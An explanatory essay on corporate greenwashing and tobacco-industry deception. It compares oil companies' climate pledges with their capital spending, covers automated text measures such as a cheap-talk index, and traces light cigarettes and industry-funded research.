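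Companies under pressure can also publish more without revealing what matters most to investors. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng studied American companies from 2003 to 2016 and found that those with poor environmental records devoted more of their disclosures to matters with little effect on their finances, and less to matters that could affect their share price. These companies published bad news as well as good, which would make their selective disclosure harder to notice.

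### Which drivers have evidence behind them

*Mapping the greenwashing research landscape* (Forliano, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 articles and found that most of the theories researchers use concern a company's surroundings, such as social expectations and pressure from outside groups. A popular theory can still be wrong, but the best measurements also concern outside pressure.

The evidence on scrutiny is fairly good because it comes from both the 45-country study and the American registry. But both compare companies that differed in many other ways, and neither is recent. The registry is also good evidence that companies exploit loose reporting rules. A later international study, *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance*, found that voluntary carbon reporting in developed economies often hides worsening performance. The FTC's case count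 is weaker evidence because it isn't compared with a time or place where enforcement was strict. The evidence that growing companies exaggerate comes from a single industry.

The idea that penalties cause silence still rests mainly on Lyon and Maxwell's model. Companies do sometimes keep quiet about their achievements, which researchers now call "greenhushing", according to Forliano and colleagues. Kim and Cheng cite a 2018 study in which some companies did so to avoid accusations of greenwashing. None of this shows how many more companies would go silent if penalties rose.

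These theories have not made greenwashing easy to predict. Lyon had expected it to decline, and its recent growth surprised him, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*.

The drivers inside companies have the least direct support. Delmas and Burbano took the organizational drivers largely from research on unethical behavior and on how companies share knowledge, and the individual ones from psychology. Bonuses, poor communication and optimism plausibly lead to false green claims, but testing this would require records of how managers came to approve particular claims, which outsiders seldom see unless a lawsuit or leak reveals them.

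## How oil companies' words compare with their spending

Large oil companies publish how much they spend each year on wells, refineries, wind farms and other long-lived assets. This capital spending reflects the business a company expects to run in ten or twenty years. Readers have good reason to doubt a company that says it is moving away from oil while it puts nearly all its capital into oil.

### BP from 2000 to 2026

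In 2000 BP adopted a green and yellow sunburst as its logo and "Beyond Petroleum" as its slogan. Nine years later its chief executive still considered BP an "oil company", as Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) note in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*. BP's highest reported annual spending on alternative energy between 2009 and 2020 was $1.6 billion, in 2011, the year after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. From 2010 to September 2018, BP put little more than 2% of its capital spending into low-carbon energy.

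In August 2020, BP said in its *Form 6-K* (2020), a filing with the American stock market regulator, that it expected to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. Production would fall from 2.6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, with gas converted to its equivalent in oil. BP also aimed to increase its renewable generating capacity from 2.5 gigawatts to about 50 by 2030, and its low-carbon investment from about $500 million a year to about $5 billion. It planned to spend $14 billion to $16 billion a year in total until 2025.

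The plan impressed some critics of the oil industry. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP Announces It Will Cut Oil and Gas Production 40 Percent* (2020), Kathy Mulvey, who ran the group's fossil fuel accountability campaign, called the production cut "a breakthrough". Oil Change International (2020), another campaign group, pointed out that the 40% left out BP's large stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft. The notes to BP's filing contained other generous definitions. BP included convenience stores in its "low carbon and other energy transition activities", and it would count a wind or solar project toward the 50 gigawatts once it had made the final decision to invest, even if it later sold its share.

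The low-carbon share of BP's capital spending rose from 3% in 2019 to 17% in 2021, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance (2023), a nonprofit that rates companies. The stockbroker James Sharp (2022) reported that in February 2022 BP expected to put more than 40% of its capital spending into "transition growth" businesses by 2025.

A year later, BP made its first retreat, S&P Global (2023) reported, lowering its target for cutting emissions from the oil and gas it extracts from 35–40% by 2030 to 20–30%. Since these emissions depend mainly on how much BP extracts, the lower target allowed for more production. Bernard Looney, then chief executive, argued that the world needed an orderly transition that kept affordable energy flowing.

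That spring, in BP's *2023 annual general meeting* (2023), the chief executive told shareholders that the share of capital going into the transition businesses had risen from about 3% in 2019 to about 30% in 2022. BP used the same figure in its sustainability report for 2022 and called it "change – at scale", though the 30% included convenience stores. According to BP's *Our transformation*, a web page from March 2024, the transition businesses received $3.8 billion in 2023, or 23% of capital spending, but only a little over $2.5 billion of that, or about 15% of capital spending, went to low-carbon activities. Up to a third of the "transition" money therefore went into something other than low-carbon energy, probably mostly shops.

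In February 2025, BP dropped every aim it had announced in August 2020 (*Growing shareholder value*, 2025). It would invest about $10 billion a year in oil and gas and produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, up to a million more than it had planned five years earlier. It would also cut investment in the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year from its earlier guidance.

| Period | What the figure covers | Share of BP's capital spending |
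|---|---|---|
| 2010 to September 2018 | Low-carbon energy | Over 2% |
| 2019 | Low-carbon energy | 3% |
| 2021 | Low-carbon energy | 17% |
| 2022 | Transition businesses, including convenience stores | 30% |
| 2023 | Transition businesses, including convenience stores | 23% |
| 2023 | Low-carbon activities only | About 15% |
| 2025 to 2027 (planned) | Transition businesses | About 10–15% |

BP then reported write-downs of around $4 billion for the last quarter of 2025, mostly on transition businesses (BP, 2026). A company writes down an asset when it accepts that the asset is worth less than its accounts state. In October, BP expected a further $3 billion to $4.5 billion in write-downs, again mostly on low-carbon businesses (Norman, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*, 2026). The final figure was about $4 billion, primarily for the solar company Lightsource bp and for offshore wind (Morningstar,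 *BP Slashes Net Debt as Earnings Soar*, 2026). BP earned $8.46 billion in the same quarter, beating forecasts (The National, *BP posts highest quarterly profit in 18 years*, 2026). Meg O'Neill, chief executive since April, is due to present an updated strategy on December 15 (Financial News, *BP third-quarter underlying profit rises to $8.5bn from $5.7bn*, 2026).

### Four companies over twelve years

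BP is only one company, and it talks more than most. Li and colleagues compared it with Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil over the years 2009 to 2020. The products of these four companies account for more than 10% of the world's carbon emissions since 1965.

The study first counted 39 keywords from four groups (climate change, transition, emissions and clean energy) in each company's annual reports and divided the counts by report length. In Shell's reports, mentions of "low-carbon energy" rose from 59 to 503 and mentions of "renewable" from 3 to 91. BP's use of the transition keywords rose from 50 to 418. Chevron used the word "climate" 45 times in all twelve years, while BP used it 171 times in 2020 alone.

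They then asked 25 questions about each company in each year, 14 about pledges and disclosures and 11 about actions. A company scored +1 if its documents showed the pledge or action, −1 if they showed the opposite, and 0 if they showed neither. For example, a company scored +1 for a year in which it pledged to produce less oil and gas because of climate change, and −1 if it announced higher production.

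Pledge scores rose over the period, especially at BP and Shell after 2016. Action scores were considerably lower than pledge scores at all four companies in most years. BP had by far the highest pledge scores, and the action scores of Chevron and ExxonMobil never rose above zero.

Li and colleagues defined "action" broadly. Five of their eleven questions about action are about whether the company has drawn up a strategy, and a sixth is about whether it publishes its clean-energy spending. A company could therefore earn more than half the points for action without cutting oil production. The companies scored poorly even on this lenient test, which makes the evidence of a gap between their pledges and actions more convincing.

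In the last step, Li and colleagues examined the companies' spending. No company published its clean-energy spending in a consistent form, so they relied on outside estimates of the share of capital that went to clean energy.

| | BP | Shell | Chevron | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy keywords | Rose sharply after a dip | Rose steadily | No marked rise | Rose, but reports are hard to compare |
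| Net-zero pledge by the end of 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Step-by-step plan to move to clean energy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clean energy's share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Over 2% | 1.33% | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Oil and gas production over the period | Rose | Rose | Rose | Fell |

Production figures also need an explanation, as the last row shows. ExxonMobil argued that cuts by one company would only shift production to another, yet it was the only one of the four whose output fell consistently, from 4.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to under 3.8 million in 2020. Li and colleagues attribute declines in production to low oil prices and find no climate strategy behind them.

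Some of the companies' actions contradicted their pledges. In its 2019 annual report, BP pledged to shift investment away from fossil fuels, and in the same year it added 58,000 square kilometers to the area where it could explore for them. Shell said it would stop exploring in new areas after 2025, then enlarged its undeveloped exploration acreage by more than 38,000 square kilometers in 2020, perhaps to get ahead of the deadline. Shell had also pledged to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but it published a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion.

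Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing are well-founded until the companies' words, actions and investments match. This verdict fits BP and Shell better than Chevron and ExxonMobil, which spent almost nothing on clean energy but said openly that they meant to keep developing oil and gas. On this subject, the two American companies were closer to Delmas and Burbano's "silent brown" firms than to greenwashers. (Li and colleagues also cite research showing that ExxonMobil misled the public about climate science for more than 20 years, a different and graver charge.) Measuring the gap between words and spending therefore makes BP look bad, even though it spent the most of the four on clean energy.

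The study also ends in 2020, too early to test BP's new plan. It covers neither the jump in low-carbon spending in 2021 nor the retreat that followed.

### Oil companies' share of the world's renewable energy

In *Oil and gas industry’s marginal share of global renewable energy* (2025), Marcel Llavero-Pasquina of the Autonomous University of Barcelona and his co-author examined the energy assets of the 250 largest oil and gas companies. They found that these companies own 1.42% of the world's operating renewable capacity. In Europe, where the big oil companies have talked most about the energy transition, fossil fuel companies own 1.8% of renewable assets, according to Denys's *Fossil fuel industry’s contribution to global deployment of renewable energies is “marginal”*. Llavero-Pasquina concluded that these companies should have no part in governments' decisions on climate policy.

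The figure is strong evidence that oil companies are not leading the move to renewable energy, but weaker evidence about whether a given company kept its word. Power companies and specialist developers build most wind and solar farms, so an oil company could own a small share of the world's total while spending a large share of its own budget on renewables. The figure also counts only what companies own today, which leaves out projects they developed and then sold. BP intended to count such projects toward its 50-gigawatt target.

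Low-carbon energy spending by seven of the largest oil companies then fell from around $24 billion in 2024 to about $8.3 billion in 2025, the lowest total since 2019, according to an estimate by the brokerage Equirus Securities reported in IANS's *Oil majors reduce low‑carbon spending to invest in hydrocarbons* (2026). The drop of nearly two-thirds may partly reflect how the brokerage counted acquisitions and defined low-carbon, so its size is less certain than its direction. The companies' investment in oil and gas rose. S&P Global also found that the big companies made most of their cost cuts in their low-carbon and chemicals budgets.

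### What the companies can say in reply

BP can fairly answer that it spent real money, much more than it would have needed for advertisements if it cared only about appearances. It wrote down around $8 billion in two quarters, mostly on solar and similar businesses that it had bought. In 2020 it also cut its dividend, partly to free money for the transition, even though shareholders notice such cuts at once.

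BP can also answer that investors punished it for trying to shift away from fossil fuels. TerraDaily reported that shareholders were pressing BP to raise its share price when it changed course in 2025. According to Norman, Elliott Management, an investment firm that presses companies to change, had built a stake of more than 5% and wanted BP to drop its green commitments and spend more on fossil fuels. Li and colleagues accept that renewables generally earn the big oil companies less than their traditional business. If so, a board that owes its shareholders a good return can keep a promise like BP's only as long as they tolerate it.

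One of BP's 2020 promises was to cut emissions from its own operations by 30–35% by 2030, and by early 2025 it had cut them by about 38%. Li and colleagues would have given it no credit for this, because they deliberately left actual emissions out of their indicators. They reasoned that emissions per barrel fall anyway as technology improves and that total emissions depend mainly on output. Operational emissions also cover only BP's own sites and the energy it buys, while most of the harm comes when customers burn the fuel. The carbon intensity of the energy BP sold, which includes that burning, fell by just 2% between 2019 and 2022, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. A company can also lower its operational emissions by selling an oil field, which then keeps emitting under a new owner.

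Investor pressure does not explain everything. TotalEnergies, which also has shareholders to satisfy and produces more oil and gas than BP, still had a large renewables business in early 2026, S&P Global reported. Some of BP's own investors doubt that oil was the safer choice. Nick Mazan of the shareholder group ACCR, quoted in *BP steps up cost cutting as profits slide*, said that oil and gas extraction had caused 75% of BP's write-downs and losses on sales since 2020, and that BP had made its low-carbon business a scapegoat. But BP had far more capital in oil and gas to lose, so the 75% figure alone does not show which business was the worse investment. That would require dividing each business's losses by the money BP had put into it.

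### Whether an abandoned plan counts as greenwashing

If BP's board meant what it said in August 2020, the company failed to carry out a sincere plan, like the well-meaning hotel manager whose housekeepers changed the towels anyway. Calling that failure greenwashing would discourage other companies from making ambitious plans. Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which companies respond to activists by going silent, suggests one way this could happen.

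The evidence mostly suggests that BP was sincere at first. It attached dates and amounts to its promises, which a company planning to break them would have had reason to avoid, and the low-carbon share of its spending rose more than fivefold in two years. In 2022, its low-carbon investment reached $4 billion, the top of the range it had promised for 2025. But much of that came from large acquisitions, and investment fell below the range the next year. A company can meet a target for annual spending "by 2025" with one year of acquisitions, without sustaining that level of spending.

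BP may still have advertised the plan after its leaders stopped believing in it. A BP web page dated March 15, 2024 stated an aim to raise the share of investment going to businesses other than oil and gas, and BP's yearly report on its net-zero ambition used the heading "Destination unchanged" (BP, 2024). Eleven months after the web page appeared, the chair, Helge Lund, announced the new strategy and said the board had worked on it with the chief executive for the past 12 months, which would mean the work began before the page appeared.

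These overlapping dates don't prove deceit. A board can consider a change of strategy for months without expecting to adopt it, and a listed company cannot announce every option it is discussing. Settling the matter would require board papers that show what the directors believed in March 2024. If they already expected to retire the targets, "destination unchanged" was greenwashing, even if the original plan was sincere.

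The 30% figure is easier to judge because we can do so without knowing what anyone intended. BP disclosed that the total included convenience stores, so the statement was true. But a shareholder who heard it in a speech about transforming an oil company would probably have assumed that wind farms made up more of the total and convenience stores less. BP had the narrower low-carbon figure and could have led with it.

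Even a sincere plan can give a company credit it never earns. Environmental campaigners praised BP's production cut on the day BP announced it, ten years before it was due, and BP could withdraw the promise after receiving the praise. The investors Westphal and Zajac studied made a similar mistake when they rewarded companies for pay plans the companies never used. A cautious outsider can give a little credit for a promise with a deadline, more for money spent, and most of the credit only once the harm has decreased.

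### Measuring the gap across thousands of reports

Li and colleagues closely read the documents of four companies. Researchers who want to compare thousands of companies need to automate the reading, and the simplest method is to count keywords.

Keyword counts are easy to produce and repeat, but they show only that a company raised a subject. "We will cut our carbon emissions" and "carbon taxes threaten our profits" both contain the word "carbon". Dividing the count by the report's length creates another problem, because a short report can look greener than a long one. A hypothetical 20,000-word summary with 100 climate terms scores 5 per thousand words, while a 200,000-word full report with 400 scores only 2. ExxonMobil published only summaries of its annual reports until 2020, and its score dropped markedly when it published a full report for that year.

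Language models process each word in the context of its sentence. Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues introduced one for climate texts in *ClimateBert* (2021). They took a small general model that had learned English by guessing hidden words and trained it the same way on more than two million paragraphs about climate from news stories, research papers and company reports. ClimateBert made roughly 4% to 36% fewer errors than general models on tasks such as sorting paragraphs and checking claims. Researchers adapt it to a new task by training it on examples that people have labeled, such as paragraphs that do or do not contain a commitment, and it then labels the rest.

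Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used ClimateBERT to build a cheap-talk index, which they applied to more than 14,000 annual reports in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024). The model first selects the paragraphs about climate, then those that describe a commitment or action, and finally separates the specific ones from the vague ones. The index is the share of commitments that are vague:

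*cheap-talk index = vague climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments*

Ten invented sentences, each standing in for a paragraph, show how this works.

| Sentence | About climate? | Commitment or action? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climate change is a challenge for all of us. | Yes | No | – |
| 2. We will cut our refineries' emissions by 30% by 2030, from 2019 levels. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
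| 3. We are committed to a lower-carbon future. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. New carbon taxes could reduce our profits. | Yes | No | – |
| 5. We will play our part in reducing global emissions. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. The board approved a dividend of ten cents a share. | No | – | – |
| 7. Last year we spent $200 million on two solar farms in Spain to cut emissions. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. We aim to shrink our carbon footprint wherever practical. | Yes | Yes | No |
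| 9. We opened 40 convenience stores. | No | – | – |
| 10. We will work with partners on clean hydrogen. | Yes | Yes | No |

Six sentences contain a commitment or action (2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10), and four of these are vague, so the index is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. If the company deletes sentences 5 and 8, the index falls to 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, even though its conduct has not changed. If it deletes every commitment, the index has no value because the denominator is zero. Silent companies were also a problem for the selective-disclosure score of Marquis and colleagues.

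The index seems to reflect a real difference between companies. Bingler and colleagues found that companies with more cheap talk had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Companies that investors had targeted for pressure on climate used less cheap talk, while companies that supported voluntary disclosure used more. These are correlations, so they don't show that investor pressure made companies more precise. They fit the evidence from the American greenhouse gas registry, where companies that volunteered to report had faster-growing emissions than those that didn't.

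But the precision of a promise is not a reliable guide to whether a company means it or will keep it. BP's August 2020 announcement gave amounts and dates for production, investment and renewable capacity, so it would probably have scored low on the cheap talk index. BP dropped all of those aims less than five years later. The index would have been more useful for the "Beyond Petroleum" slogan, which committed BP to nothing anyone could check, but it covers annual reports, and the public mostly saw the slogan in advertisements.

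Comparing words with spending, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but a company can close the gap between the two by promising less instead of spending more. BP's words matched its spending better after February 2025 than before because it had stopped promising to produce less oil.

*Corporate Greenwashing Detection in Text* (2025), by Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, reviews research on automated detection and divides the work into smaller tasks, such as finding climate-related passages, recognizing commitments and judging how specific they are. Models do many of these tasks well, but very few texts have an agreed label of greenwashing, so researchers can't train a model to recognize it directly or measure how often the model would be wrong. Instead, they test models on the smaller tasks and have to assume that vague or selective language is a good sign of greenwashing.

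Agreed labels for greenwashing are scarce because the text alone doesn't show whether a claim is true, and better models won't change that. Two companies can both write "we cut our emissions by 20% last year" when only one of them did. A person labeling the text would need to know what each company emitted and, for a sentence about the future, what its managers intended. Court rulings against oil companies' advertisements supply a few reliable labels, but only for cases that someone thought worth bringing. Text analysis can therefore help an investigator choose which of 14,000 reports to read first, but the investigator still has to compare the chosen reports with emissions records and accounts.

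## Tobacco companies' safer products and funded research

When researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer in the early 1950s, American cigarette makers sold filtered and later "light" cigarettes that seemed safer, and they paid for research that made the danger look unproven. These responses conflicted, because advertising a safer cigarette implies that other cigarettes are dangerous. The companies recognized this early. *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), a federal appeals ruling from the D.C. Circuit, describes a 1953 planning effort in which they agreed that no company would suggest its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's. They later promoted low-tar brands to worried smokers anyway.

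### How light cigarettes passed the test

Health authorities supported low-tar cigarettes at first. Most smokers were unable or unwilling to quit, and tobacco tar caused cancer when researchers painted it on mice, so a cigarette that delivered less tar seemed likely to cause less cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) calls this a valid conclusion from what people knew at the time.

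In 1966 the FTC told cigarette makers that they could publish tar and nicotine figures if they used a standard test. A machine took a two-second puff of 35 milliliters once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. According to an FTC notice in the Federal Register (2008), the test was meant to compare brands on equal terms, never to imitate a human smoker.

Over about 50 years, machine-measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60%, but the National Cancer Institute found that the disease risks of smoking did not fall with it. Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so if a cigarette delivers less, they take larger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply or smoke more cigarettes. Cigarette smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who get their usual amount of nicotine this way also take in about as much tar as before.

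The design of the cigarettes made this easy. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers could easily cover them with their lips or fingers. David Burns, the senior scientific editor of the National Cancer Institute's report, told CancerNetwork that the industry now had "the perfect cigarette", one that it could advertise as low in tar but that still delivered a satisfying dose of nicotine.

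The following invented example assumes that undiluted smoke is equally strong in both cigarettes and that covering half the holes halves the share of air.

| | Puffs | Size of each puff | Share that is air from the holes | Smoke inhaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cigarette, machine | 10 | 35 ml | None | 350 ml |
| Light cigarette, machine | 10 | 35 ml | One half | 175 ml |
| Light cigarette, smoker covering half the holes | 12 | 39 ml | One quarter | 351 ml |

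The machine correctly measures half as much smoke from the light cigarette as from a regular one. A smoker who used to puff exactly like the machine gets the full amount back by taking two extra puffs, making each one slightly larger and covering some of the holes in the filter, perhaps without noticing.

Smokers do not always compensate fully. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a study of Japanese men, measured urinary cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Going by the ratings, men who smoked 0.1 mg cigarettes should have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine as men whose brands averaged 1.1 mg, but their cotinine was more than half as high (535 against 1,010 nanograms per milligram of creatinine, which corrects for how dilute the urine is). The men chose their own brands, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the figures on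 the packets greatly overstated the difference in their nicotine intake.

### Why an accurate test misled smokers

The machine worked as the FTC had specified, and nobody needed to falsify a reading. It failed as a guide to safety because it puffed every cigarette in the same way, while smokers changed how they puffed in response to the cigarette. Manufacturers also knew the machine's puffing pattern in advance and could design a cigarette that scored well on the test but delivered much more to the smoker. Low tar scores might have predicted lower risk if companies had achieved them in a way that smokers could not undo. Once companies achieved them with air holes, the scores no longer reliably indicated the danger. Any published safety test, including one for AI models, could fail in the same way if developers can improve the score without changing what happens in use.

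This was means-ends decoupling for the authorities, who sincerely expected low tar to help. But the D.C. Circuit described evidence that the companies were aware by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to bring health benefits, and that for some time they understood compensation better than health officials or regulators did. Their conduct was closer to advertising a safety measure after being warned that it might not work.

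Light cigarettes also discouraged quitting. The National Cancer Institute notes that many smokers switched to them instead, even though quitting reduces the risk of disease. A smoker who believed the label could therefore end up worse off than one who never saw it, even if both inhaled the same amount of tar per cigarette.

The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008 over the objections of all four major American cigarette makers. In comments summarized in the Federal Register, they argued that consumers would be confused without a uniform method. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", in which each company would choose its own way of measuring. This was a reasonable concern, since companies could replace a bad common test with worse ones of their own. But the common test gave smokers ratings that differed between brands in ways that hardly mattered to their health.

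A harsher test does not solve the problem either. Massachusetts and Canada developed methods with more intense puffing and some or all of the ventilation holes blocked. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke* notes that these methods give higher readings and smaller differences between brands, but still rank the brands. The paper describes a World Health Organization (WHO) proposal to limit toxic substances per milligram of nicotine instead of per cigarette. That makes sense if smokers keep their nicotine intake steady, because puffing harder raises the toxic substances and the nicotine together.

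### The Frank Statement and the research council

On January 4, 1954, cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the United States. In it they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also said they believed cigarettes were not harmful and promised to fund objective research by scientists of unimpeachable integrity.

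The research promise owed much to John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

The companies did pay for research, so they kept their promise in part. The council had a scientific advisory board, but it also funded "special projects" meant to produce favorable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court, describes how company lawyers directed research paid for through the council and through the lawyers' own special accounts. The companies then regularly cited the scientists' conclusions as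 disinterested, without revealing who had funded them.

Research of this kind can be accurate and still help the companies that fund it. A careful study of air pollution and lung cancer, for example, adds to knowledge, but a press office can also cite it as a sign that nobody knows what causes the disease. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the strategy was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". For this to work, smokers only had to believe that the safety of cigarettes was unsettled.

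The Frank Statement was less clearly a lie when it appeared in 1954 than its reputation suggests. Kessler (2006), the trial judge's opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so in 1954 a company could say with some justification that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer. It had much less excuse for claiming to believe that cigarettes were harmless, because the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. They maintained for more than 40 years that the question was open, about 30 of them after the scientific consensus had formed.

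### What Judge Kessler's ruling established

In 1999, the United States sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organizations under a racketeering law that also covers organized fraud by companies. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, heard the case without a jury. The trial lasted nine months. In that time, 84 witnesses testified in court and the judge received almost 14,000 exhibits, many of them the companies' own documents.

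These documents show what the managers knew, which is evidence that critics of corporate promises usually lack. A Brown & Williamson document from the late 1960s contains the line "doubt is our product". The Tobacco Institute was the industry's main public voice, and its vice president for public relations warned its president in writing that someone might find the industry was making false or misleading statements to sell cigarettes. The companies had also set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to study secondhand smoke, in a way designed to hide their involvement.

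Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for over 50 years about the health effects of smoking and secondhand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine, and light cigarettes. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. According to the introduction to her opinion, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), lawyers played a central part in this by telling scientists what to study and what to avoid, and by vetting papers before publication.

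The government did not win on every claim. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Kessler found that it had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. The finding matters for the history of light cigarettes because misleading people about a product is a different offense from withholding a safer one.

On appeal, the companies argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protected their statements and that the law did not cover a group of corporations. They did not challenge any of Kessler's findings of fact. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling but dismissed the trade organizations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

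Kessler barred words such as "light", "mild" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. She could not make them give up their past profits or pay for a national program to help smokers quit, because the appeals court had held that the racketeering law allows only remedies against future violations. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrective advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, more than a decade after she ordered them.

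### Who wrote the reviews of passive smoking

Someone who wants to know whether passive smoking is harmful will probably turn to a review article, which summarizes many studies. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 such reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Of these, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of those 39.

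The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that those 29 reviews make up 94% of the reviews by affiliated authors, which implies that such authors wrote 31 in total. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Not affiliated | 75 | 10 | 13% |

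Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. Affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion. The odds of finding passive smoking harmless were about 88 times as high for affiliated authors as for others. The plausible range is wide, from 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews found passive smoking harmful, but even 16 would be a very large effect.

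The study doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Kessler's account of lawyers identifying "friendly" witnesses suggests they often did. Either method fills the journals with reviews that favor one side, so the difference matters little to readers. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who funded them.

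There is also evidence that the industry influenced the writing itself. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examined an industry-funded review whose conclusions about secondhand smoke and infant deaths changed. According to the study, the industry pays to have favorable messages published, so readers have little protection even if academic authors formally control the final text, as defenders of such funding argue they do.

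### The foundation that Philip Morris International funded

The 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and American states dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. In September 2017 Derek Yach, who had once run the WHO's tobacco program, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Philip Morris International pledged it $80 million a year for 12 years. By then the company was also selling heated tobacco, which is warmed rather than burned. The foundation described its aim as ending smoking, and it promoted "harm reduction", the idea that smokers who don't quit should switch to something less dangerous.

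Most of the public health world refused to work with the foundation. The deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada turned down its money in January 2018, as *Heated tobacco products* reports, and the WHO told governments to stay away from it. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a strongly critical account, attributes the rejection entirely to how the foundation was funded and its position as a proxy for the industry, not to a judgment on what it advocated.

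The foundation disclosed its funder, whereas the Center for Indoor Air Research had tried to hide where its money came from. But industry money can be harder to recognize when it comes through an intermediary. In 2020 a medical journal published an article on smoking and COVID-19 by Patwardhan, a doctor and paid director of a research center. The article stated that neither Patwardhan nor the center had received tobacco industry money. A *Correction* (2021) disclosed that the center had received grants from the foundation for some of its projects, though Patwardhan had no specific funding for the article. Patwardhan may not have considered the foundation part of the industry.

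The foundation ended its funding agreement with Philip Morris International in 2023, after a final grant from the company, and renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024. It now says it takes no tobacco industry money. Ending the agreement removed one source of influence, because the company can no longer threaten to withhold payments. But the foundation began with the company's money, and the new name makes that history harder for a casual reader to find.

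### When the safer product may really be safer

Unlike light cigarettes, vapes and heated tobacco products do not burn tobacco, and burning produces most of the worst substances in smoke. Smokers who drew harder on a light cigarette to get more nicotine also got the tar, but a vape user who draws harder does not take in as much tar as a smoker would. This is a good physical reason to expect less harm, though not to expect none.

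Much of the independent evidence supports the same conclusion. The medical research network Cochrane concluded with high certainty in a 2025 review that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people stop smoking than patches or gum do. It found no clear sign of serious harm from them, but the longest studies had followed people for only two years, and lung cancer takes decades to develop. Britain's National Health Service tells smokers that vaping is substantially less harmful than smoking. The WHO, however, argued in 2023 that e-cigarettes had not been shown to help whole populations quit, and warned that they were drawing in children who had never smoked.

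In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Philip Morris International advertise that smokers who switch completely to its heated tobacco device, IQOS, reduce their exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused to let it claim that switching reduces the risk of disease. Under the FTC's earlier puffing-machine tests, smokers had to infer for themselves how exposure affected disease. In July 2025 the FDA authorized sales of Juul e-cigarettes, judging that the benefit to adults who switch outweighed the risk to young people, but said that authorization did not mean they were safe.

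A tobacco company that calls vaping less harmful than smoking is probably right about smokers who switch completely. People who vape but keep smoking benefit much less, and teenagers who would otherwise have used neither product don't benefit at all.

Even so, one reason to distrust the claim is that the company would very likely make it whether or not it was true. Barnes and Bero's figures allow a rough estimate of how much less a reader learns as a result. Suppose a reader thinks a new product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and that every review would call a harmless product harmless. If industry-affiliated authors also call a harmful product harmless 94% of the time, their approval should raise the reader's confidence that the product is harmless only from 50% to about 52%, even if their review is entirely correct. If unaffiliated authors make that mistake 13% of the time,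 their approval should raise it to about 88%.

A company can use a true claim for a misleading purpose. Even if Philip Morris International is right about heated tobacco, officials who accept its science may become more willing to listen to it on cigarette taxes. Philip Morris USA had already paid for programs to help smokers quit. In *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) found from the company's internal documents that regulatory concerns drove its interest in helping young people quit. The programs may still have helped some of them.

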